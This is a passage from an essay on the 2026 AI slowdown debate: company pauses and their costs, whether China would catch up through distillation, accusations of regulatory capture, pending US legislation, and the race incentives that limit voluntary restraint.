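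Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what all this cost them. OpenAI claims that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Martin reports that AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its shares fell the week before it announced its delay, then rose by about 10% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but it doesn't support the fear that investors will punish any company that slows down.

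Meanwhile, other companies kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Users quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #196* strongly praised the last of them, Gemini Neon. If Google's customers and researchers gain from those weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI will have a reason to make their next pause shorter.

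### Whether China would catch up

In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. This is the most common argument in the United States against a slowdown, and it assumes that China will race whatever the others do. Mowshowitz observes that the argument applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. He would like Amodei to say whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone.

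Even if China doesn't join a slowdown, it may not catch up. The newsletter ChinaTalk examined how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI. Measured by release dates, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and the true gap may be about two months longer because US companies delay releasing their best models. If all the US companies stopped for six weeks and the Chinese companies kept up their pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to about five and a half months.

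But Chinese companies may not be able to keep up their pace, because they rely partly on American progress. They train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), and they buy specialised training data a few months after US companies do, at a much lower price. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding close behind the leader. US companies have about 16 times as much computing power, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation reduces that lead by about half.

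ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, US companies wait longer to release finished models. Chinese companies would then wait longer for something to copy, so the gap in underlying ability would stay about the same or might grow. In the second, the government limits how much computing power US companies use, or how much they use AI to do AI research. They would lose part of their lead, but less than one might expect, because each further step in ability takes several times as much computing as the one before. If having 16 times as much computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so US companies that gave up half their computing power would lose only about that much.

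These estimates are rough, and ChinaTalk warns that evidence about distillation is scarce, but they weaken the argument that a US slowdown would benefit China. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its new protections cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If protections like these hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on American progress, so a US slowdown will do less to slow China.

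Amodei wants to keep China behind while cooperating with it on safety. He supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and other advanced technology, and he has welcomed a new US–China channel for reporting AI incidents. Chinese officials have reason to see a slowdown on these terms as an attempt to preserve the US lead. The state-run newspaper Global Times, which Romero quotes, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both governments could fully understand the danger and still disagree about the purpose of such a slowdown.

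### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports a similar view in Silicon Valley, that Amodei wants to slow AI progress and shut out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam responded to Amodei's November essay by arguing that established companies would end up writing the rules because only they can afford large legal teams. He also objected that Amodei offers no way to keep regulators in check.

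The details of the proposal address some of this. It would exempt smaller companies, as Diario TI explains in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A waiting period before new models are allowed to help build their successors would also heavily restrict Anthropic, because METR found that Anthropic's models substantially speed up its own research.

However, a company near the frontier can gain even from a rule that slows it down, if the rule keeps its competitors behind it. A newcomer would lose its exemption once it neared the frontier, and would then have to pay for audits and evaluators out of a much smaller income than the leading companies have. Anthropic could want the law for both safety and profit, and nothing it has published can show how much each motive matters.

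The suspicion does harm whether or not it is justified. A warning can help stop a race only if the other players believe it, and a rival who thinks Anthropic is protecting its business will learn nothing about the danger from Amodei's essays. Delays are harder to dismiss than essays because a company gives something up when it delays. This is a good reason to pause first and ask for laws afterwards, as Anthropic did in November.

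### What had become law by December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States still had no binding limit on the pace of AI development. Lotz notes that the states have led on regulation while the federal government argues about whether to overrule them. California's 2025 law requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't slow them down.

Congress had several proposals before it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The three export bills would restrict what China can buy but would not limit what American companies can build. Members were negotiating over whether to include them in a defence bill that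 must pass before the end of the year.

Safety legislation has become more likely since the Democrats won the midterm elections, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that they take control of Congress in January 2027. Public concern about AI contributed to this shift, which fits Parfit's suggestion that people in a democracy who understand a dilemma can vote for a way out of it. Voters' understanding has not yet led to a law, and the president, who can veto one, opposes slowing down.

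Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. He argues that a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, and that only a law can make every company comply.

### Why agreement has not slowed the race

Structural incentives could explain most of this record. OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened their promises to allow for competition. Anthropic waits 14 days, though its chief executive recommends at least 60, and both companies released new frontier models within weeks of calling for restraint. Amodei himself had described the trillions of dollars at stake as the "trap" in a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz.

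Pausing may also get harder for companies, even if they become more frightened. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but will fall further behind once AI does most of its rivals' research. If a rival works at twice the old speed, a one-month pause puts the company two months behind, measured at the old rate of progress.

The structural argument does not predict everything in the record. Companies did stop first, and commitments spread. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI matched the promise within a day, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to four more companies. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." As one way it works, he describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost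 always become much more interested in the practice. Engineers' awareness then changes their employers' incentives, so the awareness claim could be true even if executives respond only to incentives.

It is slow, however. Three and a half years passed between the statement on extinction and a voluntary six-week delay. In September 2026, Amodei estimated that a swarm capable of taking over the internet could arrive between March and September 2027, which would give a new Congress two to eight months to act. He also admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

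Both explanations assume that everyone knows about the danger, which is doubtful. Trump and Sacks don't accept that the United States should slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry as a whole had no need to, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns. These men have heard the warnings but either don't believe them or draw a different conclusion from them. They control a government and one of the richest AI companies, so the danger isn't common knowledge among the people whose decisions matter.

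The danger may not be common knowledge even among those who signed the statements. Amodei believes that the risk of disaster, r, depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that with the right choices it can be "very small". Someone who believes this, and who thinks his own company is the careful one, can agree with the statements about extinction and still conclude that he should stay ahead. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would find out in time.
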